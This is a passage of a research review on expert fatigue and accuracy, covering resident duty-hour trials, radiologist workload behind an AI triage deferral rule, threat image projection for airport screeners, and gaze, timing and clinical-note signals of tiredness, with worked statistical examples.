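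Deaths are also an insensitive measure of doctors' performance. In the 2004 trial, interns on the traditional schedule made 176 serious errors. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors caught 91 of them before they reached a patient, 58 reached a patient without detectable harm, and 27 caused harm. Interns could therefore make a third more errors with almost no change in the death rate, especially in a hospital that checks their work well. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* advises readers of this research to separate errors without consequences from outcomes such as preventable harm and deaths.

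An even simpler explanation may be that the limit did not give interns more sleep. iCOMPARE monitored 398 interns for about two weeks, and they slept about seven hours a day whether or not their programme kept the 16-hour limit. A limit that adds no sleep is unlikely to prevent errors caused by tiredness. Sleep loss does impair performance in the laboratory. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a review of 60 studies in which residents' test performance dropped by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake.

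| Trial | What the shorter shifts changed | Errors | Deaths | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues, 2004 | 16 hours instead of 24 or more, with an extra intern | Fewer: 100.1 compared with 136.0 per 1,000 patient-days | No significant difference, but too few patients to tell | Nearly an hour more per day |
| FIRST (surgery) | 16-hour limit for interns instead of flexible hours | Not measured directly | Equivalent, as were serious complications | Not measured directly; residents rated their rest |
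| iCOMPARE (internal medicine) | 16-hour limit for interns instead of flexible hours | Not measured directly | No significant difference | About the same |
| ROSTERS, 2020 (children's intensive care) | 16 hours instead of 24 or more, with more patients per resident | More: 97.1 compared with 79.0 per 1,000 patient-days | Not a main outcome | 3.8 hours more per week |

Another trial compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care. It found no difference in harm to patients, in residents' well-being or in continuity of care, according to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, which advises French hospitals on staffing.

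### Handovers and night float

If doctors work 24-hour shifts, they hand over each patient once a day. With 12-hour shifts there are two handovers a day, and at each one the next doctor may miss something important. A hospital that shortens shifts has to accept more handovers, more patients per doctor, or both.

The 2004 trial shows that shorter shifts can help even when handovers are poor. The researchers designed a form for interns to fill in at the end of a shift, but the units never fully adopted it. Night interns often didn't know the history of patients the day intern had admitted, but errors still fell. In ROSTERS, residents handed over more patients each evening in all six units, but only three units had more errors, so handovers alone probably don't explain the increase. An older study of New York State's limits on hours found more complications when residents covered for each other's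 patients more often, but it only compared the periods before and after the change.

Many hospitals shorten shifts through night float, in which some residents work several nights in a row so that their colleagues can go home. Landrigan and colleagues planned to use night float in 2004 but decided against it because night-float residents often know the patients less well and may also be short of sleep. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* cites a survey on one surgical service in which 76% of residents agreed that night float had harmed continuity of care.

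Continuity matters less in radiology, where most cases end when the radiologist signs the report. The same article cites a study by Mann and Danz in which radiology residents missed 1.7 diagnoses per 23-hour shift and 1.0 per nine-hour night shift. If both figures cover the whole shift, the residents missed fewer diagnoses per hour on the long shift (0.07) than on the short one (0.11). We can't tell which shift was safer without knowing how many images the residents read on each.

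Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, gave 23 residents six short computer tests after day shifts and again after night-float shifts. After nights, the residents responded more slowly on a test of attention and impulse control and got fewer answers right on a reasoning test. Three other tests showed no significant difference, and the residents did slightly better on one memory test after nights. With six tests, two results at $p=0.02$ are only modest evidence, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

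Residents also read more studies at night, averaging 78.1 in 11.9 hours (6.6 an hour) compared with 29.4 in 9.5 hours (3.1 an hour) by day. They also slept about 25 minutes less. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, residents still did worse at night on the reasoning test, but no longer on the attention test. With only 23 people at one hospital, the study can't separate the effects of night work, longer shifts and a faster pace with much confidence. The tests didn't use images, so they can't show whether residents missed more abnormalities at night.

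### Before and after the reforms

Most research on duty hours compares patients before and after a change in the rules. Daitch and colleagues found 108 studies of shorter shifts, only eight of them randomised trials. When they pooled the studies that reported deaths, the odds of dying within 30 days were 11% lower with shorter shifts, and 16% lower in studies of shifts of 16 hours or less. In the two randomised trials in that comparison, the risk was slightly higher with shorter shifts (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05).

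The trials are more believable on this point than studies that compare earlier patients with later ones. If hospital care improves over the years for other reasons, that improvement will look like an effect of the new rules in such a comparison. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit in non-surgical patients disappeared. They also found no significant effect on complications or other harm to patients.

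The 2011 reform may have helped residents more than their patients. In research by Weaver and colleagues that the review describes, first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes after the reform, over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments, and 18% fewer lapses of attention. Fewer lapses could also benefit patients, but none of these figures measures how many errors the residents made.

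Studies based on residents' reports of their own errors tend to favour shorter hours. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* cites three surveys in which residents reported fewer errors after hospitals restricted their hours. But residents know what hours they work, and those who believe long shifts are dangerous may be more likely to notice their mistakes at the end of a long shift.

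In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, 661 residents answered a questionnaire about their work, sleep and mistakes. The odds of reporting an error were 1.87 times as high among those with more than six on-call shifts a month, and 1.66 times as high among those who slept less than six hours on working days. But residents who are on call more often also treat more patients and have more chances to make mistakes. Separating this effect from fatigue requires counting errors per patient or per case rather than per doctor.

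### Hours and caseload behind a triage system

A manager who schedules radiologists behind a triage system faces the same trade-off. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 images a day. The AI decides 520, and four radiologists read the other 480 in ten-hour shifts. The manager wants to cut the shifts to eight hours.

| Plan | Images people read | Images per radiologist per hour | Images per radiologist per shift |
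|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists, ten hours | 480 | 12 | 120 |
| Four radiologists, eight hours | 480 | 15 | 120 |
| Five radiologists, eight hours | 480 | 12 | 96 |
| Four radiologists, eight hours, AI decides 96 more | 384 | 12 | 96 |

If the manager changes only the hours, each radiologist still reads 120 images but has to read them 25% faster. The effect on errors depends on why accuracy falls. If it falls with hours at work, the shorter shift helps. If it falls with the number of images already read, accuracy at the end of the shift will be the same as before. If it falls when people hurry, the radiologists will make more mistakes. In the study of 2.9 million radiology examinations, major discrepancies were more common late in shifts and when radiologists read more cases, so a manager can't assume that only the hours or only the caseload matters.

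One way to avoid the problem is to pay for a fifth radiologist, much as the Boston hospital did. Letting the AI decide more images is cheaper, but under the deferral rule the extra 96 were better left to a person. Moving them to the AI makes sense only if the readers' gain in accuracy on the remaining 384 outweighs any loss on the 96. Moving them also changes how common abnormalities are among the images people read, which can change how they read.

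A deferral rule that accounts for tiredness therefore needs separate records of how long each radiologist has been at work, how many images they have read and how fast they are reading. If every long shift is also a busy one, the designers will be unable to separate the effects of hours and workload, as the ROSTERS researchers were. A hospital could avoid this by varying the caseload for a few weeks while keeping shifts the same length.

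## Does inserting known targets keep screeners accurate?

Airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags, partly to measure how well screeners detect threats and partly to help them detect more. The measurement works reasonably well for a team, or for one person over several months. The evidence that inserting threats keeps screeners accurate is weaker. In most experiments, people who saw extra targets missed fewer of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they became more willing to report a target more than that they got better at telling targets from other items.

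### How threat image projection works

Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, or TIP, which Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. The software picks bags at random, usually 1 to 4 in every 100, and merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other weapon into the image of each bag.
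2. The screener examines the image and either clears the bag or reports a threat.
3. If the image contained a fictional threat, a message says so, whether the screener found it or missed it. The screener then checks the bag again without the fictional threat, in case it contains a real one.
4. The software records whether the screener found the threat, when, and how long they took.

Rapiscan, which makes X-ray machines, lets managers set how often inserted threats appear, which kinds appear and how long screeners have to decide. The UK government publishes a list of approved image libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025). EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

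Using seeded targets to measure screeners' accuracy conflicts to some extent with using them to improve it, because improving accuracy means changing screeners' behaviour, which a measurement should leave unchanged.

### What the scores show about time and workload

European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups found almost the same share of inserted threats (85.5% and 85.7%).

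In the longer sessions, screeners' detection rate held steady over time when they had a low or average number of images per minute, but fell when they had many. When the number of images per minute was one standard deviation above average, each additional standard deviation of time on task lowered the odds of finding a threat by about 19%. That would reduce a detection rate of 85.5% to about 83%.

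Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the longest sessions may have come from people who still felt alert. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on, so they may have become stricter about what they flagged, as the mammogram readers in Norway and England did. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the records didn't show which searched bags were harmless.

Buser and colleagues also cite a study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which detection stayed stable at low loads. When screeners had more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Latscha and colleagues found a much smaller decline in the largest study, which covered 642,035 seeded images seen by 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. Detection fell slightly faster at high loads, but even then, the rate for someone who finds 90% of threats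 would drop by about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time on task. Working in a quiet room instead of at the checkpoint made more difference than that, and differences between individual screeners were larger still.

These studies can't show whether TIP kept detection steady, because every screener in them saw seeded threats. To find out, an airport would have to turn the seeding off for some screeners and test them another way.

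### How good a measure is it?

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million seeded threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They calculated the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took 93 seeded threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Reaching 0.9, which would be better for decisions about someone's job, took between 357 and 728. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

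The number rose because screeners got better at finding the seeds. Once most screeners found over 90% of them, their scores were too close to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of its library each year.

The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.31) between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

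However, a TIP score usually counts only hits. A screener who starts reporting threats more readily will get a better score even if they stop many more harmless bags. This matters most at airports that reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Some systems for checked baggage avoid the problem by inserting complete images of bags prepared in advance. These can include harmless bags, so the systems can also measure false alarms. Staff can also remove unrealistic images beforehand. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger found more reliable scores with such a system than with threats projected onto images of hand luggage.

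### How many seeds does it take?

Suppose an airport wants to know whether a screener who finds 90% of threats in the morning finds only 80% in the afternoon. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two detection rates, the number of seeds needed in each period is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Here $n$ is $7.84\times0.25/0.01$, or about 200. If 2% of images contain a seed, the screener must examine about 10,000 images in each period.

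| Detection falls from 90% to | Seeds in each period | Images in each period at a 2% seeding rate | At a 4% seeding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 200 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 85% | 680 | 34,000 | 17,000 |
| 87% | 1,770 | 88,000 | 44,000 |

In three hours at 5.4 images a minute, a screener would see only about 20 seeds. If they found 18, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. So one afternoon's score can't show whether a particular screener is tired.

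Collecting enough seeds is feasible over longer periods or with larger groups. In the four-month study, the average screener in the long-session group saw about 13,000 images, so collecting 200 seeds would take one screener roughly three months, or all 22 together three or four days. An airport can therefore learn how its team's detection changes over a session by pooling everyone's results from many days, though it needs somewhat more seeds than the formula suggests because results from the same person tend to be alike.

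Radiologists read far fewer images. At a 2% seeding rate, a radiologist who reads 120 images a shift would see two or three seeds each shift and need more than 80 shifts to see 200 seeds.

### Do extra targets improve detection?

If rarity makes people miss targets, inserting known targets might help them find the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises a 2007 test of this idea by Wolfe and colleagues, who used simulated baggage screening. Volunteers judged 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted this task with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a weapon, and told the volunteers after each image in a burst whether they had been right.

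With the bursts, volunteers missed rare weapons at no higher a rate than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their discriminability ($d'$) stayed about the same. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who read cervical cancer tests, found that bursts both loosened the criterion and improved discriminability. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

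Chen and Howe tried adding targets continuously, as an alternative to having two people read every mammogram. Halving the number of readers per image freed time for many catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers, who were not radiologists, searched for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. They knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them.

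In the letter experiment, Chen and Howe put the odds at about 9 to 1 that catch trials increased hits compared with double reading, 6 to 1 that they increased false alarms, and only about 3 to 1 that they improved discriminability. In the disc experiment, hits and false alarms were also higher with catch trials, and discriminability was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to follow this work with a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one. The comparison was demanding, though, because catch trials had to outperform double reading, not just a single reader working alone.

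Becker and colleagues have the best evidence for an improvement that doesn't depend on a looser criterion. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these targets when 50 "probes", extra images with a T, were scattered throughout the task and each followed by feedback. Replacing the probes with a single block of 50 images, half of them with a T, worked equally well.

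False alarms didn't rise, but they were below 2.2% in every condition, so a slightly looser criterion could have increased hits without noticeably increasing false alarms. An eye-tracking experiment addressed this possibility and found no change in the criterion or in how many items people inspected. Instead, they looked more readily at items that resembled the probes.

This improvement may not extend to other targets. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. Inserting images of guns and knives might therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar kind of bomb, and inserting lung nodules might do little to help radiologists detect fractures.

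Airports also insert far fewer targets than these researchers did. Becker's probes raised the share of images with a target to 25%, whereas TIP raises it from almost nothing to between 1% and 4%. Volunteers searching for tools still missed more targets than usual at a prevalence of 10%, so inserting targets into 2% of images probably leaves much of the low-prevalence effect in place.

### Does feedback help?

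Another of Becker's experiments tested whether probes work without feedback, and the results suggest that they help mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback on every image may be harmful when targets are rare, since Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with a stricter criterion. TIP comes close to giving such feedback, because a screener who clears a bag and sees no message knows that it contained no seeded threat. The screener may then wrongly conclude that it contained no real threat either.

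Researchers have also tried misleading people about their performance. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. In an invented example with 20 targets among 1,000 images, someone who makes five errors of each kind misses 25% of the targets but raises a false alarm on only 0.5% of the other images. False feedback that convinces them they have missed more than five should make them more willing to report a target.

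In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people with no medical training each judged 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained an inserted cancer. The researchers told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. That group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback. Its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not differ significantly, but it was more willing to report a cancer. False praise had no effect.

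In a second experiment, people received false feedback about both misses and false alarms. They missed as many cancers as before and raised more false alarms. Honest encouragement was more promising. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses, although signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not with mammograms.

| Intervention | Misses | False alarms | Probable reason |
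|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets with feedback (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) | Fewer | More | Looser criterion |
| Catch trials instead of a second reader (Chen and Howe) | Fewer | More | Mostly a looser criterion |
| Probe trials (Becker and colleagues) | Fewer | No change | Eyes drawn to objects like the probes |
| False feedback about misses (Kunar and colleagues) | Fewer | More | Looser criterion |
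| False feedback about misses and false alarms (Kunar and colleagues) | No reduction | More | Unclear |

A looser criterion can still be worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But managers might get the same effect with less effort by asking screeners to report more of the cases they are unsure about.

### When seeds look fake

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 seeded images from their airport. Of these images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that passed through the solid heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

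Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. To estimate how much this mattered, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up study, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through objects were not. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on seeded threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

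Seeds can also be too easy without looking fake. In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeded ones. A TIP score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. The score can still show whether accuracy changes over time if the seeds stay equally difficult and unfamiliar.

### Fictional patients

A seeded threat adds little work at an airport, because the screener only has to look at the same bag twice. In a hospital, each complete seeded case is an extra case to read. A 2% seeding rate would add about ten minutes to an eight-hour day of reading, but at the rate in Chen and Howe's experiments, about four of every ten images would be catch trials.

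Seeding in medicine also carries risks for patients. If software adds a tumour to a real patient's scan, a radiologist must also read the original, and the hospital must make sure nobody treats the patient for the fictional tumour. Using an old case under an invented name avoids this, but the hospital still has to intercept the report before anyone acts on it. Test cases are poorly suited to emergency work, since a fictional brain haemorrhage could delay care for someone with a real one.

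Evans and colleagues' hidden mammograms showed that known cases can be inserted secretly. Chen and Howe, however, told their volunteers about the catch trials because they thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. A hospital could compromise by telling radiologists that it inserts cases but not which ones, much as airports do. False feedback is harder to defend, because radiologists who discovered it would have good reason to distrust later feedback, including accurate warnings that they were missing cancers.

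### What seeds can tell a deferral rule

A deferral rule normally receives the expert's answers only on cases it sends to the expert. If it underestimates the expert's accuracy on some kind of case, it may send all such cases to the AI and never receive the answers that would correct the mistake.

Suppose that on a certain kind of image, a tired radiologist is right 81% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. The rule correctly lets the AI decide those images. After a rest, the radiologist is right 95% of the time, but the rule no longer sends them such images, so there is no direct evidence that they have recovered. The hospital can get that evidence from seeds, which are old images of the same kind with confirmed diagnoses, sent to the radiologist whatever the rule recommends. The hospital can score each answer immediately, whereas a new patient's true diagnosis may take months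 to emerge.

The seeds have to resemble the cases the AI keeps, and they need to include normal images as well as abnormal ones, because false alarms only occur on normal images. Ideally, the seeds would also contain the usual share of abnormal images, so that they don't change how the radiologist reads. But if only 1% of images are abnormal, a hospital would need 20,000 seeds to include 200 abnormal ones. In practice, it has to make abnormalities more common among the seeds, which may make the radiologist more willing to call an image abnormal.

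By the formula above, distinguishing 95% accuracy from 81% takes about 80 seeds in each period. Collecting them at two or three a shift would take more than a month of shifts, which is far too slow to detect a recovery after lunch. Combining seeds from many radiologists would be faster, but it would only show how the group's accuracy changes over a day.

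## Can gaze, timing or physiological signals show that an expert is tired?

As people tire, their eyes move more slowly, they look at less of each image, and doctors write more predictable notes. There is much less evidence that these changes predict mistakes. A signal that predicted mistakes would be useful to a deferral rule because it could be available for every case, whereas seeded cases take weeks to reveal a change in one radiologist's accuracy.

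### What the signals record

Eyes jump from point to point (saccades) and take in information during the pauses (fixations). An eye tracker shines near-infrared light at the eye and uses the reflection to work out where the person is looking. It can also record blinks and pupil size. According to Brunyé and colleagues, all the usual eye measures also depend on how hard the task is or how much mental work it involves, so none of them measures tiredness alone.

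| Signal | What it records | What can change it besides tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| Saccade speed | Top speed of the eye during a jump | Mental workload; how much the person expects to learn from the next point |
| Blinks | How often the eyes close, and for how long | Difficulty; motivation |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Difficulty; effort |
| Time to first look | Time before the eye lands on an abnormality | How conspicuous the abnormality is |
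| Reading time | Time from opening a case to closing it | Difficulty; length of the worklist |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute, and how much the gaps between beats vary | Exercise; stress; illness |
| EEG | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Mental workload; muscle movements |

Few researchers had used such measures in medical imaging when Taylor-Phillips and Stinton reviewed the field in 2019, and even fewer had compared them with errors.

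The time a reader takes to first look at an abnormality seems a promising sign of fatigue. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that readers who decide correctly generally find the relevant area sooner, and Hanna and colleagues found that radiologists took longer to first look at fractures after a night shift. But a system can measure this time only if the abnormality's location is already known, as it is in seeded cases but not in a new patient's.

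Reading time is available for every case, but it can rise or fall. Radiologists in a study by Hanna and colleagues slowed down and still made more errors, while English mammogram readers sped up without a significant loss of sensitivity.

### Detecting tiredness

*Saccadic eye movement metrics reflect surgical residents' fatigue* (2014) tested 12 residents before and after about 24 hours on call. They followed a target with their eyes, did two simulated keyhole-surgery tasks, and rated their tiredness every three hours. After the shift their saccades were slower and they felt more tired, but they did the surgical tasks as well as before.

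2 Minute Medicine's *Saccadic eye movements predictive of surgical resident fatigue* (2013) reports that a measure of peak saccade speed fell only about 2%, from 0.634 to 0.619, in an eye-movement task. Saccade speed did not change during the simulated surgery, so a hospital might have to interrupt people's work to test their eyes. A 2% change in a group's average may also be too small to identify one tired person.

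Other simulation studies have mixed results on whether a night on call harms surgical skill. *Sleep Deprivation Adversely Impacts Resident Performance for Simulated Arthroscopy* found that residents did worse at two simulated joint-surgery exercises after a 24-hour shift. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity* describes a study by Jakubowicz in which performance in simulated sinus surgery did not get significantly worse after 24 hours on call. Those participants were still improving with practice, which could have hidden any decline caused by fatigue.

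*AI-based analysis of radiologist's eye movements for fatigue estimation* (Pershin, Kholiavchenko and colleagues, 2022) recorded one radiologist's gaze as he read chest X-rays. The gaze measures had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of X-rays he had already read, which the study used as its reference measure of fatigue. Worklist software can count those X-rays without an eye tracker.

*Using artificial intelligence to warn radiologists about fatigue* (Sjøgren, 2022) reports that in a larger study from the same research programme, four radiologists looked at less and less of the lungs as they worked through 400 chest X-rays. This doesn't by itself show that they missed more, because radiologists may learn which areas they can safely skip.

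Outside radiology, *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used smartwatch data from emergency physicians and nurses. Its models also predicted fatigue, not mistakes in care.

EEG is harder to use at work because the person has to wear electrodes. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) plan to monitor air traffic controllers with less intrusive sensors, such as heart monitors and eye trackers, starting with volunteers who play computer games. They note that fatigue can build up without the person noticing. They also describe a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part often failed to fill in short questionnaires about their condition. Both are reasons to prefer an automatic signal to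 asking people how tired they are.

### Tiredness in a doctor's notes

Vosshenrich and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue in how much supervisors changed residents' reports. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for them in physicians' own notes. Their data covered 60 physicians and 129,228 visits to one emergency department. They trained a model to distinguish notes by physicians who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by physicians on their first shift in a week.

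The model's AUC on new notes was 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Busier physicians used more predictable wording, with fewer words such as "think" and "believe" and more words such as "clear" and "never".

An AUC of 0.60 is low, but Hsu and colleagues did not expect or want the model to predict days worked perfectly. A physician on her first shift in a week may have slept badly. If bad sleep changes her notes in the same way as a busy week does, the model will wrongly classify her as busy but may have correctly detected that she is tired. To check whether the scores reflected tiredness, the researchers compared them with facts they had not used in training. Scores were higher on overnight shifts, after weeks with irregular start times, and when the physician had already seen more patients that shift.

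They then looked at 1,017 cases in which physicians had tested a patient for a heart attack. For each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score, the share of tests that came back positive fell by 18%. The number of days worked did not predict this share. So the notes may contain information about physicians' decisions that the work schedule doesn't.

That evidence is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that almost reaches zero. The score also came from the note about the same patient, and vague symptoms might lead to both a generic note and a negative test, however alert the physician was. The researchers adjusted for the patient's main complaint, but that may not capture how vague the symptoms were. A better analysis would use a physician's earlier notes from the same shift to predict the next patient's outcome.

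The score was also 12% higher in notes about Black patients and 21% higher in notes about Hispanic patients than in notes about white patients, even though the physicians treating them had not worked more days. The gap for Hispanic patients was nearly four times as large as that between overnight and other shifts. Physicians may have paid these patients less attention, or the model may have picked up differences in the notes unrelated to tiredness. Either way, a hospital that ranked its physicians by this score would tend to rate those with more Black and Hispanic patients as more tired.

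Hsu and colleagues also found that text written by a language model got higher fatigue scores than physicians' own text, largely because its wording is more predictable. The score would therefore be unreliable in a hospital where AI drafts the notes.

### Predicting errors directly

Other researchers train their models on errors, which is closer to what a deferral rule needs. In *Predicting diagnostic error in radiology via eye-tracking and image analytics*, two breast imaging specialists and four residents judged how likely masses in 40 cases were to be cancer. A model that combined their gaze with the texture of the image predicted their errors with an AUC of 0.79. When the researchers built a separate model for each person, the AUC was 0.84 for the more experienced readers and 0.67 for the less experienced ones.

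*Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists' eye movements* (Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues) used more data, with four radiologists each reading 1,000 chest X-rays. The model received the parts of the image that the radiologist had looked at, in order, along with measures such as the number of fixations and the share of each lung covered. It also reached an AUC of 0.79, while a simpler model using only the gaze measures reached 0.69.

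Much of the better model's accuracy may therefore come from recognising difficult X-rays. That is useful for catching mistakes, but an ordinary deferral rule already uses the image. A time-dependent rule needs evidence that the same radiologist would do worse on the same image now than earlier. This study provides little such evidence, because the researchers tried to keep fatigue low. None of the radiologists had worked the night before, and they dictated their findings instead of filling in forms.

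| Study | Experts | Signal | What it predicted or tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saccadic eye movement metrics reflect surgical residents' fatigue* | 12 surgical residents | Saccade speed | Time on duty and self-rated tiredness | About 2% slower after a shift; simulated surgery no worse |
| Pershin and colleagues | 1 radiologist | Gaze | Number of X-rays read | Correlation 0.82 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 60 emergency physicians | Wording of notes | Days worked in the past week | AUC 0.60 |
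| *Predicting diagnostic error in radiology via eye-tracking and image analytics* | 6 mammogram readers | Gaze and image | Errors | AUC 0.79 |
| Anikina and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Gaze and image | Errors | AUC 0.79; gaze alone 0.69 |

### Why a tired expert may still be right

People can make up for tiredness, for example by slowing down or concentrating harder. *Sleep Deprivation Adversely Impacts Resident Performance for Simulated Arthroscopy* suggests that more realistic exercises may lead tired residents to concentrate more, which could explain why some simulations show no decline in performance. A detector could therefore correctly identify someone as tired even though they are not making more errors.

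The signs of tiredness can even be the opposite of the signs of error. The radiologists Sjøgren describes looked at less of each image over time, but in Anikina and colleagues' data, wrong readings tended to have more fixations than correct ones. The odds of an error were 2.5 times as high when the radiologist switched often between the two lungs. Difficult X-rays probably cause both the switching and the errors, so an alarm triggered only by sparse searches would miss many of these errors.

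People also differ when they are rested. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* cites a study from 1963, the first to track eyes in medical imaging, which already found that each person had their own search pattern. One way to allow for both the person and the case is to convert each measurement $s$ to

$$z=\frac{s-\hat{s}}{\sigma}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the value that this person usually shows on similar cases when rested, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their values on such cases. Suppose two radiologists each spend 40 seconds on an X-ray. The first normally takes 38 seconds on such images, with a standard deviation of 8, so $z$ is 0.25. The second normally takes 24 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, so $z$ is 3.2. A fixed limit of 35 seconds would flag both of them, although only the second is unusually slow. The score still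 can't show whether the second radiologist is struggling or just being careful.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Errors are rare in ordinary work, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose that a radiologist errs in 3% of cases, and that an alarm catches 70% of the errors but also fires on 20% of the correct readings. In 1,000 cases there are 30 errors and 970 correct readings. The alarm fires on 21 of the errors and 194 of the correct readings, so the chance that an alarm is right is

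$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{21}{21+194}\approx 0.098$$

or about one in ten. In Anikina and colleagues' test set, 43% of the readings contained errors, and the same alarm would be right 72% of the time there. Results from such a test set therefore say little about how many false alarms a hospital would get.

The next table shows how alarms with different AUCs would perform at an error rate of 3%. Each fires on 20% of correct readings. The share of errors caught is an estimate that assumes the scores of correct and wrong readings follow normal curves of equal width.

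| Alarm | AUC | Errors caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 20% | 3.0% |
| Gaze alone (Anikina and colleagues) | 0.69 | 45% | 6.5% |
| Gaze and image (Anikina and colleagues) | 0.79 | 61% | 8.6% |
| The example above | 0.83 | 70% | 9.8% |

An alarm that is right one time in ten can still be useful. If a second radiologist checked all 215 flagged cases in the example, they could correct up to 21 of the 30 errors. Checking 215 cases at random would cover only six or seven of the errors.

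Bulat Ibragimov, a researcher on the Copenhagen gaze studies, proposes this use. He told Sjøgren that such a system doesn't need to be close to 100% accurate, because the patient is no worse off if it overlooks something the radiologist also missed. That is true of missed alarms, but false alarms take up a second radiologist's time. At 120 images a shift, 215 extra readings would take nearly two shifts. The second radiologist might also change some correct reports.

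### What a deferral rule would need

A deferral rule uses the probability that the expert is right, so even a signal that is often wrong can inform it. If a signal as good as the alarm in the example were available before the expert read the case, the expert's expected accuracy would be 90% after an alarm and 99% without one, compared with 97% on average. The signal would change the rule's decision if the alarm fired and the AI's confidence was between 90% and 97%, or if the alarm did not fire and the AI's confidence was between 97% and 99%.

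This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the expert gets about 90% of cases right when the system expects 90% accuracy. A model can rank people well by tiredness and still get the probabilities wrong. *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that a complex model of fatigue in factory workers separated tired from rested people better than a simple one (by 0.09 in AUC), but its probabilities were miscalibrated.

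Each expert would also need a separate calibration, which takes many known errors. A radiologist who reads 120 images a shift and errs on 3% of them makes 100 errors in about 28 shifts. The hospital would have to find nearly all of those errors, including any that nobody noticed at the time.

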